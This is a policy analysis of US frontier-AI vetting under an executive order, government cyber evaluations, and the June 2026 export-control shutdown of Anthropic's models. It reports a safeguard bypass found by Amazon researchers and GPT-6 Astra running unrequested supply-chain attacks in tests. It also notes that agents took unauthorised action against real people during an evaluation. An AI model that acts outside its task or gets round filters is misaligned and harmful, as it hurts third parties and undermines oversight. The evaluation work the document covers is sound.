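Whether the hospital should wait for the testers depends on how long they need and how often they find something serious. For American models, the main time limit is in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which offers the government up to 30 days with a model before other outside organisations get it. Officials have published almost nothing about how they have used that time. Most of the recent public findings come from UK AISI and CAISI's reports on Chinese models.

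### What the order sets up

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian organisations defend their networks, until 1 August 2026 to design the scheme. Under the White House text, a developer can first ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. The answer depends on a classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks that measures hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models count after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

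After the government's period of access to a covered model, the trusted partners get access. Developers and officials choose these partners together to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public might get the model a day or six months after the partners do.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that hands over its model two days before the partners get it has still taken part. The order provides only for "access" during this period and doesn't specify which tests officials should run, whether they must write a report, or what should happen if they find a fault. Because the order rules out mandatory licensing, officials who find a serious fault have to persuade the developer to act.

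The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone grow a dangerous virus would fall outside the scheme. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service lists other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too short to reveal the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would attract spies. The order provides no new money for the scheme.

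Section 2 of the same order directs CISA to help agencies, state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". CISA therefore helps run the review while working to spread the models. That could be useful if its staff learn from the tests which hospitals can safely use a model, but it also gives them a reason to want the tests finished.

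### How the limit became 30 days

Trump rejected the 90-day draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Trump said he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, the Associated Press reported (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). He signed the 30-day version on 2 June. An earlier draft would have made the vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

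None of these accounts of the bargaining includes an estimate of how long the tests would take. Thirty days looks like a compromise between people who wanted more review and people who wanted less. It is still longer than any outside testing period miclchen collected, the longest being METR's three weeks with GPT-5.

Sean Cooksey, a BGR executive and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter limit a minor win in a document that was otherwise practically the same. He said companies still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory. Mondaq's legal analysis *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that participation may already be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

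Events in June support that reading. More than a month before the deadline for the formal scheme, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners at the government's request, and officials approved the partners one by one, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

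Such pressure from officials makes testers more likely to see the most dangerous models, but developers can't plan for it. Under a published 30-day rule, a company could schedule its launch for day 31, whereas an official's request may arrive a week before launch and set no end date.

### The scheme since August

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the text with more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), writing in *Fortune*, calls that text the current draft, and Gao reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. "Complete" may have meant only that officials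 had written the whole framework.

Officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which observers had expected to read. An official responded that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports an industry worry that companies left out of the briefing may stay out of the scheme because they know too little about it. A small developer that unexpectedly builds a very good hacking model is the most likely to be in that position.

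Despite the secrecy, the framework may contain little that is new. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says that it was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, the large developers would notice few changes, but outsiders still couldn't check whether officials treat every company alike.

Officials also told developers in August that the scheme would exclude models with publicly available weights, at least for now. The exclusion is awkward because a developer can't recall those models if someone finds a fault later. It matters more for American companies that publish weights than for Chinese developers, who were unlikely to send unreleased models to the NSA anyway.

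In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models". He didn't say whether the 30-day arrangement was running or whether any developer had handed over an unreleased model (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*, 2026). He also didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

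Kosiba was also talking about getting better AI for the NSA's own work. An agency that wants to use a model has good reason to look for faults that would harm its analysts' work, but less reason to recommend a delay. Its engineers might also spend much of the 30 days learning to use the model. The order lets developers and officials agree on limits to how the government uses a model during the review, which are presumably in the unpublished framework.

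The list of trusted partners is equally obscure. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership may be among the "hottest tickets in corporate America". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish who would get early access, or whether any foreign government would qualify. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their part in choosing partners against companies "that have any sort of conflict with the administration". Publishing the list would make such favouritism easier to spot, but it would also tell hackers which companies had the model.

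None of these reports names a model that has gone through the full process, so outsiders can't tell whether a review typically takes three days or 30. They also can't yet judge the scheme by its results.

The six companies that signed the White House's separate, voluntary accord on AI safety have firmer deadlines. Officials met them on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by the end of 2026 they would hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and that by 31 January 2027 they would adopt minimum internal standards. The auditors could increase the number of people examining frontier models, but the companies will choose and pay them.

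### What CAISI does with its access

CAISI was testing unreleased models well before the order. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and both companies later renegotiated them. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not with Meta.

The agreements also cover tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The announcement doesn't say how many of the tests came before release, how long they took, or how many led a developer to change something. The total usefully shows that CAISI, an office of about 30 people,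 was busy, but it doesn't show how much safer the models became.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. If an ordinary model refuses to write an attack program, the tester can't tell whether it could have written one. Testing without refusals shows what someone could do with the model after stealing its weights or getting around its filters. A separate test has to measure how hard the filters are to get around, because otherwise a tester could call a model dangerous without knowing whether the public could access its dangerous capabilities.

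According to NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic both described concrete security improvements that followed from CAISI's tests with UK AISI. This is good evidence that government testers can find faults that developers missed and are willing to fix. NIST doesn't say that either company postponed a launch.

Officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports of its model reviews while they carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote a letter asking for publication to resume, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

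The center continued to publish some material. NIST's list of the center's work includes reports from July onwards on three Chinese models, and later guidance on handling incidents. The joint pre-release reports with UK AISI on the same list date from the Biden administration.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models give a rough idea of how fast it can work. The developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days later. The 21-page report covers the model's general abilities, hacking skills, safeguards and security. The public summary followed on 17 July, according to NIST (2026).

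A narrower test was quicker. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says the weights had not yet been published, which suggests that UK AISI and CAISI finished within 11 days.

Both tests would have fit into 30 days. But the testers could start on release day without negotiating access, and could compare each model with others they had already tested. Looking for hidden deception in a new kind of model would probably take longer.

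CAISI also has few resources and unstable leadership. Ji told Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that it has less staff and computing power than the companies whose models it tests. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs CAISI, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

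### What the tests found

#### Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI published its results on Anthropic's model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The first part used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

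Each challenge tests a fairly narrow skill, but a real intruder has to link many skills together, so the institute also uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts and about 18 in the seven that failed. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

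Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly have finished three times. The average number of steps completed is also hard to interpret. According to TechInformed, later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that completes 22 of the 32 steps has done less than 22/32 of the work. The safest conclusion is that an AI model could now sometimes carry out the whole attack without help.

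This finding probably didn't decide how Anthropic released the model. When the company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it had already chosen to limit access to Project Glasswing's partners. The British results gave outside support for that caution, and UK AISI may have shared some of them privately beforehand.

Companies have released later models even though they can finish the simulated attack. By the time of the Kimi K3 test, four publicly available models with closed weights had finished it, the best two in six and seven of 10 attempts. Their developers may have had better safeguards by then. The simulation measures only whether a model can carry out an attack, and a company deciding on a release also has to know whether its filters will block a hacker's request for one.

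#### Chinese models

On the same network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. They tested the model after Moonshot had put it on sale, and neither institute could stop the company from publishing the weights. The result was still useful to defenders because it showed that Kimi K3, which any hacker with enough computers might soon use against them, was about as good at this attack as Opus 4.6.

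The two GLM-5.2 results also show how much the choice of test matters. The model scored about the same as Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own set of cyber tests but completed five fewer steps on the British network. The NSA's benchmark will have the same problem, because a model could exceed the threshold on one reasonable set of tasks and fall below it on another. Since the tasks are secret, a developer can't easily argue that the NSA chose the wrong ones.

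#### GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in a simulation. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

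The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous hacking, switched off. Ordinary customers use the model with these filters on, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack somebody in normal use. It is more relevant to vetted defenders who receive a less restricted version, which is closer to the one tested.

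A threshold based on cyber ability could miss this problem. Two models might be equally good at hacking, but one might stay within its task while the other attacks a stranger's software in more than a quarter of runs. Under the order, the NSA is to measure "advanced cyber capabilities", which would put both models in the same category. A trusted partner would want to know the difference when choosing which one to connect to a water company's network.

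The institute published its finding on 28 September, too late to affect the first release. OpenAI had begun giving Astra to selected customers on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Because the testers had a pre-release version, they could have warned OpenAI privately, and OpenAI could have strengthened its filters in response. The dates alone don't show whether this happened.

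Tests of this kind are also risky themselves. UK AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Longer reviews leave more time for such accidents unless testers improve their containment first.

### Thirty days and a seven-week lead

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into a single Capabilities Index. The median model to top that index has held first place for about seven weeks. If a developer waits 30 days for a government review and its rivals don't, its time in the lead falls from about 49 days to 19. A 14-day review, which some in industry wanted, would leave it about 35 days. Under the 90-day draft, a rival would typically have overtaken the model before its first trusted partner could use it.

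But if every leading developer delays each release by 30 days, each model still leads for seven weeks, because all the releases move back together. A voluntary scheme can't guarantee that everyone will wait. A company that skips the review gains up to a month on one that accepts it, so careful companies have good reason to want the rules to cover their competitors.

Losing first place also matters less to a government agency than to a developer. An analyst can keep using a model after another one overtakes it on Epoch's index. A cyber defender cares more about when hackers get a comparable model. ENISA expected open-weight models to catch up within 9 to 12 months. Defenders would notice losing 30 days, about a tenth of that time, but they would keep most of their head start.

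### An invented example: how long to wait

How long a review should take depends on what is lost by waiting, how much harm a flaw could do, and how fast the testers work. A simple calculation, using only invented numbers, shows how these factors interact.

Suppose each day of waiting causes a loss of b. The new model has a serious flaw with probability p, and the flaw will cause a loss of H if nobody finds it before release. After t days, the testers will have missed an existing flaw with probability e^(−t/k), where a larger k means slower testing. They miss about 37% of flaws after k days and about 14% after 2k days.

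The expected total cost of a review lasting t days is

bt + pHe^(−t/k)

The first part grows by b every day. The second part shrinks as the testers find more, quickly at first and then slowly. The best moment to stop is when one more day of testing would reduce the expected harm by exactly b, the price of that day. Setting the two equal gives

(pH/k)e^(−t/k) = b, so t = k ln(pH/(bk))

If pH is no larger than bk, the best wait is zero, because even the first day of testing loses at least as much as it saves.

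Suppose p is 5% and H is 1,000. The expected harm from releasing the model immediately is then 50. The table shows the best waiting time for different testers and losses from delay.

| Cost of a day's wait (b) | Slowness of testers (k) | Best wait | Flaws missed | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 days | 20% | 26 |
| 1 | 5 | under 12 days | 10% | 17 |
| 1 | 40 | 9 days | 80% | 49 |
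| 5 | 10 | 0 days | 100% | 50 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 days | 50% | 42 |

Doubling the testers' speed, from k = 10 to k = 5, shortens the best wait by more than four days and halves the share of flaws they miss. In this case, people who want the model sooner and people who want it tested better should both pay for more testers. When a day's delay costs 5, a review is worth doing only with the faster testers.

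With very slow testers (k = 40), the best wait is only nine days, because each day of testing finds too little to justify waiting longer. An official who sees only that a review took nine days therefore can't tell whether the testers are excellent or nearly useless.

In the first case, with b = 1 and k = 10, a fixed 30-day review would produce a loss of about 32, somewhat more than the lowest possible loss of 26. A 90-day review would produce a loss of about 90, which is worse than no review. If the possible harm were 4,000 instead of 1,000, the best wait would be almost exactly 30 days. If the harm were about 12,000 and testers took three times as long to find problems, the best wait would be 90 days. So whether the May draft asked for too much depends on the size of the possible harm and how quickly testers find problems, and nobody in the bargaining seems to have estimated either.

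#### How to make testers faster

The obvious way to reduce k is to spend more on staff and computers, and CAISI is short of both. Testers can also prepare before a model arrives. Building a simulated network in advance, which may take a week, lets them start an attack on the first morning. UK AISI has released a tool that saves computing time by stopping tests whose results are already precise and continuing those whose results are still uncertain. Doubling the budget won't necessarily make testers twice as fast, though, because some tests have to wait for the results of others.

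#### Where the example is too simple

The formula assumes that testers could eventually find every flaw. Some flaws may never show up, though, if the model can detect that it is being tested or if the tests are poorly designed. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final outcome. An agent that books the right flight passes, even if it made a serious mistake along the way. If the tests cannot detect half of all flaws, then with b = 1 and k = 10 the best wait falls from 16 days to about nine, and 70% of flaws get through. Better methods would then help much more than extra days of testing.

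The formula also counts a flaw as fixed once it is found. A filter may take a day to repair, but Anthropic needed five months and two new versions to make its models stay inside a sandbox more reliably. When a repair takes that long, an early warning reduces harm only if the developer is willing to hold the model back or limit who can use it.

In this example, nobody uses the model during the wait. Staged release would let some defenders start using it while testing continued, so less would be lost with each day of delay. If b fell from 1 to 0.5 and k stayed at 10, the best wait would rise from 16 days to 23, and the share of missed flaws would fall to 10%. The early users would bear some of the risk in the meantime.

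Finally, a single value of H doesn't show who bears the harm. A developer loses sales during a delay, while other people may suffer most of the harm from a flaw. If the developer expected to bear only a tenth of that harm, it would set H at 100 instead of 1,000. With b = 1 and k = 10, the best wait would then be zero days for the developer but still 16 days for everyone together.

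## Whether export controls can do the work of safety review

Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to hold back a model whose developer wants to release it too soon. An export control does, because it makes serving foreign customers without a licence illegal. The Commerce Department used one on two frontier models in June 2026, and both were offline within five hours. But export law is meant to keep technology from foreigners, and a model with a broken safeguard is also dangerous when Americans use it.

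### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried a general approach with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers, capped the number of advanced chips that some of them could buy, and put the weights of some models on the export control list. The rule exempted open-weight models because, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, nobody can contain a model's spread once its developer has published it.

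Export controls on model weights help guard against theft or an unwise sale, but they do little about a customer who uses deceptive prompts to bypass a model's safeguards, because that customer never receives the weights.

In May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department also adopted a policy of not enforcing it. Thirteen months later, officials who wanted to stop a particular model had no working rule about models to apply, so they wrote to the company that made it.

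### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave a few Project Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

The US government, UK AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden hacking abilities. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved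 the release. But an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause. The official may have meant the phone calls that came after the launch.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the call had been about something else. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's side who said the company was answering a request for feedback.

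The next day, senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that the bypass was narrow and did not unlock the model as a whole. The officials wanted him to fix it or withdraw the model, and Herrera and Nolan report that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. That included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everybody.

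The two sides still disagree about what happened that afternoon. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Anthropic says it got an ultimatum, no technical details and no real request to cooperate. Both accounts could be partly true, since three tense calls in one afternoon might feel like begging to the callers and like an ultimatum to the person answering.

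Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The department had evaluated "diversion risks", and Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols for future releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked until 30 June, when the department lifted both controls after reviewing the national-security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The public could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

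### How serious the fault was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic describes as less capable, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, including the much older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

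If so, the report itself contained nothing that a hacker could not already get elsewhere. This is weaker evidence about the bypass, which might also unlock more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and to none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Officials disagreed. They had asked the NSA to look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", a White House official told Cai and Haslett. Anthropic complained on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence.

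CAISI could have judged whether the safeguards were adequate. According to Anthropic, its researchers tested the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary of their view deserves some caution, but if it is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as too weak to allow foreign use.

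During the shutdown Anthropic trained a new filter, which stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would still have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few replies that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and 100 attempts at the same trick would be fairly easy to spot.

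The new filter also blocks more legitimate requests, mostly from programmers writing and debugging ordinary code. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, but even a small increase can affect many people. If programmers sent a million such requests a day and the filter wrongly blocked one more in every 200, it would block 5,000 more requests a day.

Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so if the company is right about the danger, the new filter improved safety only slightly. It helped more if officials were right and the bypass would have worked on harder targets.

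### The government's reasons

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and they do not all point to the same remedy.

Lutnick's letter cited a power to stop technology from reaching foreign military-intelligence users. Reuters took this to mean officials feared use by military spies in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg, which saw the same letter, wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions and only cited the relevant laws. Anthropic also said the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

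David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, stressed the bypass, which he said a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated. He said that it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Amodei had refused to fix it. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem. On the day of the order, an official had told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

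There was also a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the order. The NSA had reportedly been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, which suggests that Amazon's report prompted the order but was not its only cause.

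| Reported reason | What would deal with it | What a ban on foreigners alone would do |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard on Fable 5 could fail | A better filter | Stop foreign hackers who obey the ban, but leave Americans free to use the bypass |
| Foreign military intelligence might use the models | Better checks on who the users are | Cover those users, along with every ally |
| A China-linked group already had access | Finding and closing the account | Little, if the group was using somebody else's login |
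| US government systems needed patching | Time | Gain some time |

Anthropic shut the model down for everyone, which hid the mismatch in the first row. If the company had been able to check users' nationality, it could have complied fully with the letter while still offering 300 million Americans a model that officials believed could help them build a cyber weapon.

Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but the partners using Mythos 5 were meant to have fewer safeguards, so the bypass gave them little they lacked. The concern about Mythos 5 makes more sense if it was about who the partners were. The second letter fits that reading, because it restored access to Mythos 5 first, by listing approved organisations.

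Some observers suspected another motive. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). That is hard to explain if hacking ability was the problem, though officials could answer that nobody had brought them a similar report about another company's safeguards.

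### A scale for failures of safeguards

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic distinguishes three broad kinds. A minor jailbreak unlocks something that the filter blocks only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classifies Amazon's finding as minor.

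On 30 June the company proposed a more detailed scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take a user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models?
- **Breadth:** for how many different kinds of attack does the same technique work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** does it work on the first try, or does it take skilled prompting and many attempts?
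- **Discoverability:** is it already online, or would someone need specialist knowledge to find it?

According to Anthropic's published account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two questions. The account gives less information about the other two. A technique could be easy to find and use and still do no harm if it only produces what a free tool would. A technique that takes an expert a week to develop but then lets him attack dozens of kinds of system is more worrying, because a hostile government can afford to hire the expert.

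The proposal does not yet set out how to combine the four scores, or at what total a government should step in. It also gives developers a good deal of discretion in scoring their own models' failures, and they have a reason to score them low. CAISI could do the scoring instead.

Capability gain has another problem, because the existing tools used for comparison change over time. Suppose one company's safeguards fail, and its model lets users find a new kind of flaw. If the next company's safeguards fail in the same way, that jailbreak scores low because it adds nothing beyond "existing tools". After several releases, everyone could have an ability that would have scored high at the start, even though no single jailbreak looked serious. A regulator could reduce this problem by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026.

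### Is an answer from a server an export?

Export law normally starts from a list of controlled items. The Commerce Department can also require one company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public notice or comment. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule.

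The June letter relied on two powers. The first, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, covers military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the worry about foreign spies some factual basis, but the firm finds no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, as the letter did.

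The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. For example, if a company in California shows the plans of a controlled machine to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as exporting the plans to Canada.

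#### What counts as a release

The rule applies only if the company has "released" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a release has to reveal the technology. Seeing an item briefly does not necessarily reveal the technology, and neither does having potential access to the item. A Fable 5 user sends a question to an American server and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design.

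In 2014 the bureau advised that running software online is not an export, following similar opinions in 2009 and 2011. Mayer Brown points out that all three are still on the bureau's website. The firm also treats the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that lawmakers thought the bureau needed more power over remote users.

An Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights is in a different position, because the weights are the technology. The letter's case was therefore strongest for the company's own foreign engineers. Rozenshtein observes that Anthropic may have needed some of these engineers to fix the problem.

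#### The department's best replies

Commerce never had to defend its reading in court, but it had two serious arguments available.

The first is about distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This moves much of the model's ability out of America even though the weights stay there. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied abilities from its models this way. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to working backwards from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes recover source code this way, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. If that laborious copying does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation would make answering questions one. This response works for foreigners inside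 the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an ordinary export.

The second argument, which Rozenshtein raised, is stronger and concerns the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model writes instructions for a controlled hacking tool, those instructions may be controlled technology, and there is no doubt that they were released, because the user received them.

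But this argument justifies blocking only dangerous answers, and most answers are translations, spreadsheets and travel plans. To block the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The legal question then depends on the safety tests, which the two sides had disagreed about from the start. The letter also named the models rather than their answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers might help someone build.

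Lawyers reached different conclusions. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export attorney, calls the government's case persuasive because officials who fear a leak should stop it first and settle the technical merits later. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also have violated the First Amendment, since courts have treated published code as protected speech. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's text weakened the government's case somewhat because it tied a worldwide ban to a provision about particular countries.

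#### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Some of its developers work in Canada and had lost access to Fable 5, which Legion called an "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop officials from doing the same to OpenAI, Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports.

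The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether answering a prompt is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Commerce can use the same theory again, and the next developer to receive a letter will know no more than Anthropic did about whether a court would uphold it.

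### The order as a safety review

The letter worked as an emergency measure. Officials heard about the bypass on a Thursday, and the models were offline by Friday night. That speed would have been reasonable if the bypass had let strangers attack power stations, since a month of hearings would have been far too long.

Switching the models back on took 18 days, less than the 30-day review in the executive order. But a pre-deployment review happens before customers depend on a model. Here, customers had spent three days building the models into their work when they lost access without warning. The same 18 days of testing in May would have delayed the launch without breaking any customer's software.

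The order was weakest on evidence, because Lutnick did not have to publish a test result, show Anthropic a written finding or say what would satisfy him. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) lists twelve questions about these gaps from four members of the House of Representatives. They asked which technical evaluations supported the finding, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and whether it had followed the consultation and public-notice steps that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked who could decide to restore access, and on what criteria.

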